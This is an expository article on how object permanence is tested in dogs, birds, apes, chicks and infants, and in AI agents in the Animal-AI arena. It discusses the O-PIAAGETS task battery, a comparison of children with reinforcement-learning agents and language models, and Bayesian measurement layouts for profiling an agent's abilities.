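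Fiset and LeBlanc also compared trials in which the dogs could see the experimenter with trials in which barriers hid her. The dogs did somewhat better when she was visible, but only at the two middle boxes, which were closest to her. If she had been giving away the answer with small movements, they should have done better at the end boxes too. Fiset and LeBlanc thought the dogs were using her as a landmark. She also distracted the dogs, who watched the container's whole movement on only about 81% of the invisible trials in which they could see her. When they stared at her instead, they chose wrongly 93% of the time.

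When dogs fail to find an object they didn't see move, the container used to move it may be the cause. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that carrying the reward in a container made dogs worse even at *visible* displacement, which they otherwise find easy. The container may attract dogs so strongly that it overrides what they know about the reward's location, or dogs may not treat the reward and the container as separate things. Müller's result doesn't show that dogs would pass without the distraction, but it does make failure on the standard task poor evidence that they can't track an object they don't see move.

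### Moving the hiding place instead

Two other tasks don't use the carrying container. In a transposition, the experimenter hides the food in one of several cups and then moves the cups around, as in a shell game. In a rotation, the experimenter turns a platform or beam that the cups stand on. In both tasks, the food still moves while hidden, but it stays in the cup where the subject saw it go.

In 1996, Doré and colleagues found that dogs did well when the container hiding the object moved and left a gap, but very poorly when an empty container filled that gap. Holly Miller, Thomas Zentall and colleagues thought the same effect might explain why dogs fail when a beam with a container at each end turns by 180 degrees. After the turn, the empty container stands where the full one was, and the scene looks as it did before. In 2009, they tested 34 dogs with such a beam. Some dogs watched the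 beam turn, and others walked around it on a lead.

| What happened after the food went in | Correct choices (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| The beam turned 180 degrees | 34% |
| The beam turned 90 degrees | 82% |
| The beam turned 90 degrees behind a barrier | 53% |
| The dog walked 90 degrees around the beam | 82% |
| The dog walked 180 degrees around the beam | 81% |

The 34% is well below chance, which suggests that the dogs were drawn to the place where the food had gone in. After a quarter turn, neither container was in the other's old position, and the dogs did well. The barrier trials and the cup of treats hidden in the base of each container make smell an unlikely explanation. The barrier trials also count against cues from the experimenter, whom the dogs could still see.

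But a dog could succeed on the quarter turn by staring at the full container throughout. Miller and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem, in which the dog may associate the bowl with food, then the container with the bowl, and so approach the container. Such a dog doesn't need to represent the hidden food. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?*, a follow-up by Miller, Rebecca Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall, addressed the staring explanation by adding a delay between the rotation and the search. Zentall and Kristina Pattison report in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* that dogs showed considerable memory for the displaced object. That counts against uninterrupted staring, but a dog could also pass by remembering only which container to approach.

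*People permanence* tests something closer to the original inference by hiding a person. A dog watched someone disappear behind one of two screens, and that screen then moved next to the empty one. In a second experiment, the dog also saw that the person was no longer behind the original screen, so the person had to be behind the other. The study tested 75 pet dogs. The dogs could find their owners, but only some could find a stranger. Control trials ruled out smell, the sound of the person moving, and a learned link between some visible movement and a reward.

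This is the best evidence that dogs can infer an unseen transfer, but with only two screens the task requires very little inference, because a dog that finds one screen empty and keeps looking has only one other place to go. In 2001, John Watson and colleagues had tried to distinguish reasoning by elimination from persistence by timing dogs and children as they searched behind three screens. A searcher who reasons by elimination should become more confident after finding the first two places empty, whereas one who relies on association should become discouraged. The children tended to speed up on the way to the third screen, and the dogs slowed down.

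Dogs are good at following a hidden object when its hiding place visibly moves, unless another container takes the old position. The evidence that they can infer that an object has moved from one hiding place to another is much weaker. A single pass-or-fail score for "invisible displacement" would hide this difference.

### Which species pass with adequate controls?

In 2014, Kelly Jaakkola reviewed the evidence for invisible displacement across species and concluded that only great apes had clearly passed. *Testing New Transposition Task Stimuli and Procedures with a Military Macaw* (Wrape and Hammonds, 2019) summarises the review and reports that 36 of its 40 studies lacked blinding, controls for associative rules, or both. (Blinding means that the person who might influence the animal does not know where the object is.) The dogs and dolphins tested in two of the other four studies failed.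 A third study reported success in Goffin's cockatoos, but the experimenters had moved the rewards with magnets, and many birds can sense magnetic fields. The fourth was the only convincing pass. Jaakkola also argued that an animal could solve the simplified tasks by keeping its attention on the moving cup.

Irene Pepperberg, who had tested grey parrots on the shell game, objected in 2015. In her experiment, the experimenter hid a nut under one of three covers, then swapped that cover with another. Of her two parrots, Alex chose correctly on every trial and Griffin made one mistake. Pepperberg cited evidence that neither smell nor social cues explained such results, and complained that critics could describe almost any success as associative learning. Jaakkola accepted her point about smell and largely accepted the one about social cues, but still wanted a parrot study with adequate controls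 for association.

Both sides had a point. Nobody can rule out "associative learning" in general, because the term doesn't specify which cup the parrot will choose. But an experimenter can test a specific rule, such as "choose the cup touched last", by arranging trials in which it leads to the wrong cup. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more trials that test such rules before crediting the parrots with tracking the hidden object.

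For example, in 2006 Collier-Baker and colleagues gave two chimpanzees the standard task, with controls for following the experimenter's cues and for choosing the first box visited, the last box visited or a box beside the container. The chimpanzees showed no sign of using any of these strategies. This is good evidence that some chimpanzees can solve the task, but two animals are too few to show how many can.

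Barth and Call (2006), in *Tracking the displacement of objects*, gave six displacement tasks to 24 great apes and 24 young children. The two groups mostly performed at similar levels, and both had most trouble with 180-degree rotations. When three cups turn through 180 degrees, the middle one stays where it is. The children, at two and a half, scored above chance on average in these rotations, but generally below chance when correct choices of the middle cup were left out.

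The same problem affected Wrape and Hammonds's own experiment, which they designed to remove every cue. They taught a macaw called Redd to find a card marked X among cards marked O. The experimenter turned three cards face down and shuffled them without knowing which was which, and used new cards on every trial. There was no food under the cards to smell or hear. Redd found the X on 49 of 104 trials, or 47%, where chance was 33%. On some trials, however, the shuffle left the X where it started. When Wrape and Hammonds counted only trials on which the X had definitely moved, Redd was right on 24 of 58, or 41%, which is not reliably above chance.

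This failure is only weak evidence that macaws can't track a hidden object. Redd had chosen the X on only 69% of trials when it was face up, so he often made mistakes that had nothing to do with tracking. He also chewed nearly every card he picked and seemed to enjoy it, so the chewing may have rewarded him for wrong answers.

The list of species that pass is still changing. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* reports success in another group of birds. The 39 Icelandic horses tested by Rørvang, Ničová and colleagues (2021) in *Horses' (Equus caballus) Ability to Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks* solved only the visible version. Whether a species passes depends a lot on how the experimenters moved the cups.

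### Chicks with little or no experience

Adult animals have seen thousands of things disappear and come back, so their success doesn't tell us how much they had to learn. Researchers can find out by testing newly hatched chicks. A chick imprints on the first moving object it lives with, which means it becomes attached to the object and tries to stay close to it. The experimenter can use this attachment instead of food.

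In 2011, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised each chick alone with a small object and got it used to rejoining the object after it moved behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chicks faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant. Only one could have hidden the object. The object would have stuck out above the other screen, for instance, or at its sides. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could hide the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck it.

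Following the object to the place where it vanished would not be enough to pass this test, because the chicks had to take its size into account. A chick that just liked large screens would make some of the same choices, though. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can use an object small enough for both screens to hide. A chick that is matching the screen to the object should then lose its preference, and a chick that likes large screens should keep it. (AI researchers have since built simulated versions of this task and of the cup tasks.)

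Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks had still practised rejoining an object behind a screen. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues controlled their chicks' experience much more tightly. According to the forum post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, they hatched the chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers where video screens displayed a virtual object. They even served the food in shapeless mounds in transparent containers, so that the chicks would not see one thing hide another.

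For four days, eight chicks saw the object move around an otherwise empty virtual room. Two screens then appeared, and the object went behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen than near the other, at least for about the first 30 seconds. If they had chosen at random, all eight would have been right only once in 256 tries. In a harder version, a screen moved to the object, covered it and went back to its starting point. Seven of the eight chicks stayed nearer that screen for about 15 seconds. They had last seen the object in the middle of the room, so they would have gone to the wrong place if they had simply returned to where they last saw it. However, they might have been attracted to the screen because it had just moved.

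The second experiment gave half the chicks evidence against object permanence. Over four days, all eight chicks saw the object go behind a screen thousands of times. When the screens dropped, four chicks saw the object where it should have been, and the other four always saw it behind the wrong screen. If chicks learned where to look from experience alone, the second group would learn to go to the wrong screen. In the test, all eight chicks stayed nearer the screen where the object had disappeared, for at least the first 15 to 30 seconds. Wood and colleagues found no difference between the groups. With four chicks in each group, they could easily have missed a small difference, but not a complete reversal.

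Wood and colleagues' main explanation is that the chick's brain is strongly biased towards learning that objects persist. They also consider that spontaneous activity in the eye before hatching may train the visual system. The forum post suggests a third possibility, that a part of the brainstem keeps a running map of directions worth approaching but never learns that objects persist. After the object disappears, the map would still mark its direction for a while, and the chick would go there.

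Any of these mechanisms would count as object permanence if the term is defined by behaviour. But for the easier test, the brainstem mechanism is effectively a built-in rule to go where the object was last seen. Such a rule would explain why chicks ignored days of contrary evidence, but it would also prevent them from adapting if the world worked differently.

### Looking instead of searching

All these tests require the subject to go somewhere or pick something. An infant who knows where a toy is may still fail because she can't reach for it, or can't stop reaching for the wrong cup. A violation-of-expectation test only requires her to watch. The experimenter shows her one event that is possible and another that is impossible if hidden objects persist, and measures how long she looks at each. If she looks longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that it violated her expectations.

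In the best-known version, which Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published in 1985, five-month-olds watched a screen swing through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped where the box would have blocked it. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way back through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

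The infants might have looked longer at the full swing only because they found that movement more interesting. The long familiarisation was meant to address this. The infants had seen the full swing repeatedly before the test, so a simple preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the shorter, possible swing. Baillargeon later showed infants the two movements with no box behind the screen and found no preference for the full swing.

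In 1999, Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer found that infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible, and suggested that the infants liked watching more movement. Infants who have not quite lost interest in an event may also prefer the familiar one, which in this design is the impossible one. To answer the objection about novelty, each experiment therefore needs a control that shows the same movements but makes both events possible.

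*Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of crows and their relatives that also covers children, reports that children succeed at finding fully hidden objects at around 8 to 12 months. Looking-time experiments suggest that they are sensitive to an object's continued existence much earlier. Infants may have the knowledge before they can use it to guide a search. Alternatively, the two tests may measure different things, with looking requiring only that the visual system register a mismatch.

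Dogs give similar results. Pattison, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The case of the disappearing bone*, adapted the drawbridge test by placing a bone-shaped biscuit behind a rotating screen. Dogs looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the biscuit than when it stopped. Zentall and Pattison describe related tests in which an object went behind a screen and came out a different colour or size. The dogs again looked longer than when the object was unchanged.

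Novelty is a stronger objection to the colour and size tests, because a blue object is new to a dog that has just seen a red one. If novelty explains the result, the dog must still have remembered something about the red object to notice the difference, but it need not have expected that object to be behind the screen the whole time.

Search tests and looking tests can also produce different results for the same movement. Using a looking test, Kelly Hughes and Laurie Santos found in 2012 that adult rhesus macaques, but not young ones, expected a hidden object to be in the correct place after a 180-degree rotation. Dogs failed when they had to search after that rotation. These results don't justify ranking macaques above dogs, because the dogs had to resist going to the old location, while the macaques only had to watch. A fair comparison would require giving both species both tests, with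 the same containers and rotation.

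## Hidden-object tests for agents in a simulated arena

A simulated arena removes several rival explanations that complicated the dog experiments. There is no experimenter to glance at the right box, and the food has no smell. Researchers can show every subject the same hiding event, then run it again with one wall moved. But they can't take basic abilities for granted. A hungry dog wants food and can walk around a box to get it, whereas an AI agent may be unable to get around the box.

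### The Animal-AI environment

Animal-AI is a 3D simulation built for experiments by both AI researchers and comparative psychologists. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe a square arena 40 units across, containing an agent one unit wide. The agent views the arena from its own position, either as an image or through a fan of rays that detect what they hit and how far away it is. At each time step it can move forwards or backwards, turn by six degrees, move and turn together, or do nothing.

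Green and yellow balls take the place of food. Touching one earns a reward in proportion to its size, and touching a green one also ends the episode. Touching a red ball or a red zone on the floor takes away reward and ends the episode. The children who later played these tasks knew the red zones as lava. The agent usually loses a little reward at every step, which gives it a reason to hurry. Experimenters often keep an animal hungry before a test for a similar purpose.

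Researchers build tasks out of walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. Walls can be opaque or transparent, so the same layout can hide a goal or leave it in view. Researchers can freeze the agent at the start, so that it sees a goal roll away before it can follow. They can also switch off the lights for a set period, which blacks out the agent's view while everything in the arena keeps moving. The software logs the agent's position at every step, which shows where it went first as well as whether it reached the goal.

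Animal-AI came out in 2019 with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. More than 60 entrants submitted agents without having seen the 900 test tasks. The tasks were split into ten levels, ranging in difficulty from fetching food in an open arena to using blocks as tools. Level eight covered object permanence and working memory. The winning agent, Trrrrr, had trained for 70 million time steps on tasks chosen by its developer. Children aged 6 to 10 later played 40 of the competition tasks and did better overall than the best agents.

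Voudouris and colleagues also ran the 900 tasks with a rule-following agent that had no memory and headed for any good object it could see. It would have finished 27th out of 64. It did well on a level in which the lights went out for part of each task, so a blackout does not necessarily make a task depend on memory, because the agent can carry on if the goal is in view when the lights come back on. The researchers also trained two learning agents, each on 300 of the 900 tasks. One would have finished 25th and the other 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random.

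The competition's hidden-object tasks had no matching versions with the goal in view, so an agent that failed one might have lost track of the goal or got stuck on a ramp.

### How O-PIAAGETS separates permanence from steering

Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) introduced a much larger set of tasks for testing object permanence in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. They called it O-PIAAGETS, short for Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites, in a reference to Piaget. The full battery has more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and more than 250,000 basic tasks that do not.

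Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* that an agent that knows where a goal is may steer badly and run out of time, while another may reach the goal just by repeating a movement that earned rewards before.

The battery therefore has three types of task. Test tasks hide the goal, while control tasks keep the same general layout but leave the goal in view. Basic tasks check skills such as approaching a goal, climbing a ramp and avoiding red zones. A competent agent without object permanence should pass the basic and control tasks and fail the test tasks.

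The 2024 study that compared AI agents with children used three designs from the battery.

| Design | What happens in the test | What changes in the control | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | A goal drops into one of three walled compartments, each with its own ramp | The walls are transparent or absent | 1,512 | 432 |
| Grid | A goal drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor | The holes are too shallow to hide it | 192 | 240 |
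| Chick | A goal rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall | The goal stays in view | 126 | 1,454 |

In the cup task, the agent can climb into a compartment but cannot get out, so it gets only one choice, like an animal that may lift only one cup. The chick task is based on the experiment in which chicks had to choose a screen that could hide the object they had imprinted on. Some versions have one wall, and others have two, one of which is too low to hide the goal.

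In the blackout versions of the chick task, the lights go out while the goal is still midway between the two sides. When they come back on, the goal is behind a wall. The agent must work out which side the goal is on from the direction it was rolling, or from which wall could be hiding it.

### The last-seen place and the largest wall

An agent can pass the cup tests with a shortcut, going to where it last saw the goal, because the goal drops into a compartment in full view. The shortcut also works for the grid tests. In the chick task, it fails after a blackout because the agent last saw the goal in the middle of the arena. In some versions, an agent that goes there falls into lava.

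An agent can pass many of the chick tests with a different rule, "go behind the largest wall". That rule doesn't help in the cup task, where the three walls are equally wide, or in the grid task, which has no walls. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the designs together in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* because neither rule is enough to pass both the cup and the chick tests.

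The pairing helps only if researchers report results for each design separately. Burden and colleagues generated results for two imaginary agents that followed the last-seen rule on a large selection of O-PIAAGETS tasks. The agents passed 99% and 94% of the tasks overall, because only 36 of the tasks were chick tests. Anyone who saw only these overall scores would have thought the agents tracked hidden objects almost perfectly.

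An agent could still pass most trials in both designs by combining the rules, going to the last-seen place on ordinary trials and to the largest wall whenever the lights had gone out. An agent trained on a mixture of the tasks might well learn this strategy. Blackout trials with two equally large walls would reveal it, because only the goal's earlier movement would show which side is correct.

### Thirty children and ten trained agents

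Voudouris and colleagues tested 30 children aged 4 to 7 in Cambridge, half of them five-year-olds. The children used a small handheld controller to help a farmer collect apples while avoiding lava. They started with a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks, which they could repeat as often as they liked, and then played 38 object permanence tests.

The AI agents faced 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 were object permanence tests. Ten of the agents had learned by trial and error from rewards, five with an algorithm called PPO and five with Dreamer-v3. PPO directly adjusts the agent's behaviour to make rewarded actions more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of the arena and uses it to predict what will happen next, which gives it a more obvious way to keep track of something out of view.

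Each algorithm produced one agent from each of five training curricula, and the agents' numbers below refer to these.

| Curriculum | Training tasks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All basic tasks | 2 million |
| 2 | All basic tasks and 300 controls | 4 million |
| 3 | All basic tasks and all controls | 8 million |
| 4 | All basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 tests | 6 million |
| 5 | All basic tasks, all controls and 300 tests | 10 million |

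For comparison, the study included several agents that moved at random and one that followed fixed rules. The rule-following agent moved towards a goal when it saw one and away from any red zone it saw. If it stopped or had a wall in front of it, it went around. It kept no record of what it had seen, so it provides a baseline for how far an agent can get without memory.

These are the percentages of tasks passed by the children, the two kinds of baseline agent and some of the trained agents.

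| Subject | Basic | Cup control | Cup test | Grid control | Grid test | Chick control | Chick test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Memoryless rules | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Random movement | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
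| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence. The children did about as well when the goal was hidden as when it was in view, while the memoryless agent did much worse in all three designs. Older children tended to do better. Four-year-olds passed 68% of everything they played and seven-year-olds passed 86%, although there were only three seven-year-olds.

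The study also gives overall scores of 73.6% for the children and 42.8% for the memoryless agent, but these come from very different mixes of tasks. More than half of the memoryless agent's successes were on chick controls, where it could see the goal, whereas most of the children's tasks were tests. If we count only tests and weight the three designs in the same proportions as in the children's session, the children score about 66% and the memoryless agent about 27%.

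### What an agent could score by guessing

The random agents passed only 6.7% of the cup tests, and most of their failures probably occurred because random movement rarely takes an agent up a ramp and into any compartment. An agent that could climb well and picked a ramp at random would pass about a third of the tests, so a more capable agent without memory could score much higher than the memoryless agent's 11.5%. The memoryless agent struggled with the layout even when the goal was in view, passing only 41.8% of the controls. The children's 60.8% is still well above a third, but that gap is smaller than their lead over the memoryless agent.

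The chick tests have the opposite problem, since an agent with no memory passed almost half of them. There are only two sides, so an agent that reliably reached one or the other would find the goal about half the time. Alternatively, the memoryless agent may have followed its rule for getting around a wall and then seen the goal on the other side.

To find out, we would need to know which wall the agent went to first, just as an experimenter testing the household robot has to score only the first cupboard it opens. A pass meant only that the subject had collected the goal within the task's limits. Voudouris and colleagues also analysed the agents' paths, but left the results out of their short paper.

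The grid tests provide the clearest evidence that the children remembered where the goal was. The children passed 69.2% of them, compared with 3.9% for the memoryless agent, and picking a hole at random would succeed at most one time in four. But a child could pass these tests by going to where the goal was last seen. The chick tests were meant to rule out that strategy, and on those the children scored only about 20 percentage points higher than a memoryless agent. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that the children remembered where the goal had gone than that they could infer a movement they had not seen.

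It would help to report the chick tests with blackouts separately, because some chick tests had no blackout and the last-seen rule works in those too.

### Why the children did worse with the goal in view

In the cup task, the children passed 60.8% of the tests but only 47.2% of the controls, even though seeing the goal should have made the controls easier. The difference was not statistically significant. It also came from a single control task, which the children played in the tutorial while they were still learning to steer.

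The order of the tasks weakens the other comparisons as well. The children played all their controls before any of the tests, so practice could have offset any difficulty added by hiding the goal. Their nearly equal scores on the grid tests and controls therefore don't show that they found a hidden goal as easy to reach as a visible one. A better design would give them more controls and mix these with the tests.

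### Failures that say little about object permanence

Six of the ten trained agents passed fewer basic tasks than the agents that moved at random, even though all ten had trained on those tasks. Dreamer 5, which had the longest training, passed 9.8%. An agent that cannot reliably reach a goal in plain view will also fail when the goal is behind a wall, whatever it knows about hidden objects.

One possible reason is that learning the harder tasks interfered with what the agents had learned about the easier ones. The agents may also have needed more training. They trained for 2 to 10 million steps, compared with 20 million for the runner-up in the 2019 competition and 70 million for the winner. Because each algorithm produced only one agent per curriculum, an unlucky training run could also look like the effect of a bad curriculum.

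The trained agents' low scores on the cup tests also provide almost no evidence about object permanence, because none of these agents passed more than 6.5% of the cup controls, while an agent moving at random passed 12.5%.

The grid task is much more useful, because several agents could do it when they could see the goal. Dreamer 3 passed 70.4% of the controls, almost the same as the children, but only 5.7% of the tests. However, Dreamer 3 had trained on all the controls and none of the tests, so it might have failed the tests partly because they were unfamiliar.

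Dreamer 1 provides a cleaner comparison because it had trained only on basic tasks, so both versions of the grid task were new to it. It passed 44.2% of the controls and 3.7% of the tests. PPO 1, with the same training, passed 28.3% of the controls and none of the tests. Hiding the goal is the most likely reason for these drops. Practice with hidden goals did not obviously help, since Dreamer 4 had trained on 300 of the tests and passed only 5.7% of the grid tests.

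In the chick task, Dreamer 4 scored 25.4% on tests and 26.6% on controls. The similarity resembles the children's pattern, but because both scores were low, it is much weaker evidence that hiding the goal made no difference than similar high scores would be. Dreamer 4's training had also included a sample of the tests, yet the memoryless agent passed almost twice as many.

The grid results are good evidence that these agents did not use a goal's location once it was out of view, but they don't show that PPO or Dreamer-v3 could never produce an agent that does. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and curricula they used. PPO is only a method for training a network, and whether the agent can carry information forward depends on the network and its input.

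### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro into Animal-AI. All three language models could take images as input. The trained agents had chosen an action at every time step, but the language models wrote short scripts of commands to go a certain distance, turn by a certain angle, or think. After each script finished, the model received a new image and its current reward and health.

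The models attempted the same 40 competition tasks that the children aged 6 to 10 had played, four from each level, with three attempts at each task. They completed some tasks in the first two levels and occasionally succeeded in levels five, six and eight, the last of which covers object permanence. The children did better at every level, and the models never beat the ten best competition agents as a group. In a second experiment on the first three levels, Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example of a successful episode to the instructions, but this made little difference overall.

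These results provide very little evidence about object permanence. Only four of the 40 tasks came from level eight, and the 40 included no matched controls with the goal in view. Steering was also a serious problem, because the models often lined up with a goal, narrowly missed it and had to turn back, and they had at most 30 scripts per episode. The children and the competition agents, by contrast, could correct their course at every step.

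The models could also miss the event they were supposed to remember, because they received no images while a script was running. A model that turned 180 degrees in one go would not see a goal it passed halfway round. If a goal rolled behind a wall during a script, the model might never see where it went. For a fair test, the researcher would have to supply images throughout the hiding event.

When a model did see the goal disappear, its context still contained the earlier images and its own written thoughts, so it could succeed by looking back at them, as in some of the delay tests.

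All three models are now more than two years old, and newer models are much better. Mecattaf and colleagues suggested O-PIAAGETS as a next step because its tests and controls would allow more precise conclusions. Nobody appears to have published results from 2025 or 2026 for newer language models in Animal-AI, either on the competition tasks or on O-PIAAGETS. It is therefore unknown whether current models would pass the hidden-object tests in O-PIAAGETS.

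*CheeseBench* (2026) tests newer language models on text versions of published rodent experiments, with a numerical reward as the only feedback. Using text avoids the difficulty of steering in 3D, but it also means the model doesn't have to see an object disappear and then find its way to it.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied steering itself. They had several language models control simulated and real robots, including a robotic arm and a four-legged robot, using anything from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Varying the controls in the same way would be useful in Animal-AI. If a model's score on the hidden-object tests rose with easier controls, its earlier failures were at least partly due to steering. If it reached visible goals reliably but still went to the wrong wall when the goal was hidden, its failures would be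 much better evidence that it had lost track of the goal.

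## From pass rates to a profile of abilities

An Animal-AI agent that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall may be weak in object permanence, memory, vision or navigation. An overall pass rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, but fixing the agent or predicting what it will do in another arena requires knowing which ability is weak.

Benchmarks often sort tasks into categories and report a score for each. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), for example, sorts 1,000 cases into five domains, including spatial reasoning. But a task such as fetching a hidden object takes several abilities at once, and a failure lowers the same category's score whatever caused it. An agent may also score 80% in one category and 30% in another only because the first has easier tasks, as Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score*.

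Another answer is to design tasks that need only one skill. To test whether an agent can centre its view on an object, *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) starts the agent close to the object and facing it, so it doesn't have to search or travel. A task can't isolate object permanence this way, because an agent must also remember something about a hidden object to act on it.

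### Measurement layouts

In work first posted in 2023, Burden and colleagues estimate several abilities from the same set of trials. They use a measurement layout, which is a type of Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with a formula for how each effect works.

The researcher first describes what each trial demands, such as how far away the reward is, how long it stays hidden and whether there is a ramp. The agent has an unknown level of ability to meet each demand. It may also have biases, such as a tendency to turn right. The layout also includes a noise level for results that nothing else explains. The formulas give the agent's chance of passing each trial for any set of values of these unknowns.

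The researcher then infers the agent's abilities from its results. The model starts with a wide range of plausible levels for each ability, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the combinations that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. If the agent reaches distant rewards in plain view but misses nearby ones after they disappear, poor steering becomes an unlikely explanation for the misses. The result is a profile with an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each ability.

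Psychologists usually estimate hidden abilities by comparing many subjects, so one subject's estimate can change when others join the sample. Burden and colleagues instead fit a layout to a single agent's results, so the estimate doesn't depend on which other agents are tested. This suits AI, where new systems appear often, but it requires many trials that vary in the right ways.

They first tried the method on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple tasks. Two entrants, daydayup and AirbrainNM, passed 52% and 54% of the tasks, but their profiles differed considerably. Daydayup had the higher estimated navigation ability (3.5 against 1.5, on a scale up to 5.3), while AirbrainNM had the better estimated vision (1.3 against 0.7, on a scale up to 1.9). This suggests that daydayup had more trouble with small rewards and AirbrainNM with distant ones. The estimates are very uncertain,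 though, and daydayup's navigation score has a standard deviation of 1.3.

### The formula for object permanence

The layout for hidden rewards has seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving over flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. The permanence part starts with a margin:

margin = permanence ability − (number of hiding places × time hidden)

A logistic function turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and the layout multiplies this by memory performance, which is also between 0 and 1:

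permanence performance = memory performance × 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

The logistic part is 0.5 when ability equals the demand and approaches 1 as ability increasingly exceeds it. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, an agent can't make up for forgetting by being good at permanence. If nothing hides the reward, permanence performance is 1. The layout then multiplies the result by the agent's navigation and vision performance and allows for noise.

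Suppose an agent has a permanence ability of 10 and a memory performance of 0.6, and the reward disappears into one of three places for two time units. The margin is 10 − (3 × 2) = 4, the logistic part is about 0.98, and permanence performance is about 0.59. If the reward stays hidden for four units, the margin drops to −2, the logistic part to about 0.12, and permanence performance to about 0.07.

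Keeping memory at 0.6 is a simplification, because in this layout memory also gets worse the longer the reward stays hidden. An agent whose memory performance is 0.6 after two units would fall to about 0.17 after four, making the final figure about 0.02. Because longer hiding hurts both memory and permanence, they would be hard to separate with a battery that varied only the hiding time. Changing the number of places helps, since in this layout it affects permanence but not memory.

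The formula is a modelling choice based on the researchers' knowledge of the tasks. It assumes that hiding a reward in one of six places for two units of time requires as much object permanence as hiding it in one of three places for four. (The appendix describes a variant that uses the battery's longest hiding time on every trial, so it is unclear which version produced the results.) The formula also treats object permanence as a matter of degree, although psychologists usually treat it as something a subject has or lacks. An ability that declines as hiding places are added sounds more like an ability to track objects than an understanding that they persist.

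### A blind test with invented agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real agent, so Burden and colleagues invented 30 synthetic agents with known abilities. Each was a set of passes and failures that one team generated from rules it had chosen, not a program moving around an arena. A second team, which knew the battery but not the rules, designed the layout and tried to work out what each agent was like.

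One synthetic agent, for example, passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with it. Another passed 95% when the reward was on its right but only 30% when it was on its left. Some could find hidden rewards in only one or two types of task. The set also included the two imaginary agents that imitated object permanence by following the last-seen rule.

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that had object permanence but one specific weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimated permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents that the first team had built using only features included in the layout. Guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of about 0.29 if true abilities were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.5 if every agent were at one end or the other. So 0.28 is a large error, but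 0.13 is small enough to be useful.

Leaving a feature out of the layout could produce a false diagnosis. One agent usually failed when a bright green wall was present, but the layout did not include colour, so the second team reported a slight weakness with lava instead.

Another agent found hidden rewards in the cup tasks but not in the other designs. The layout did not include the type of task, so the second team concluded that the agent had weak permanence and trouble with platforms. This was reasonable because only the cup tests hid rewards without using platforms. The fitted layout predicted the agent's results on unseen tasks almost perfectly. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of a pass and the actual result, was 0.012, where 0 is perfect. Predicting from the agent's overall pass rate scored 0.250, no better than predicting 50% every time.

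So a layout can predict well and still give the wrong explanation. The mistake would show up only in a new kind of task, such as a cup task with a platform, which this agent would pass but the layout would predict it to fail. The layout predicted results on unseen tasks better than the overall pass rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, but those tasks came from the same battery as the ones used for fitting.

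Two other agents had good permanence by design, but one had a poor memory and the other became confused when there were many hiding places. The second team gave both somewhat low permanence scores, partly because the layout makes permanence depend on memory and on the number of places. Before retraining an agent with a low permanence score, it would be worth checking whether its failures vary with the hiding time, the number of places or the type of task.

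### Why the imitators went unnoticed

The second team credited both imitators with object permanence. Their estimated permanence was as high as that of an agent that passed every task.

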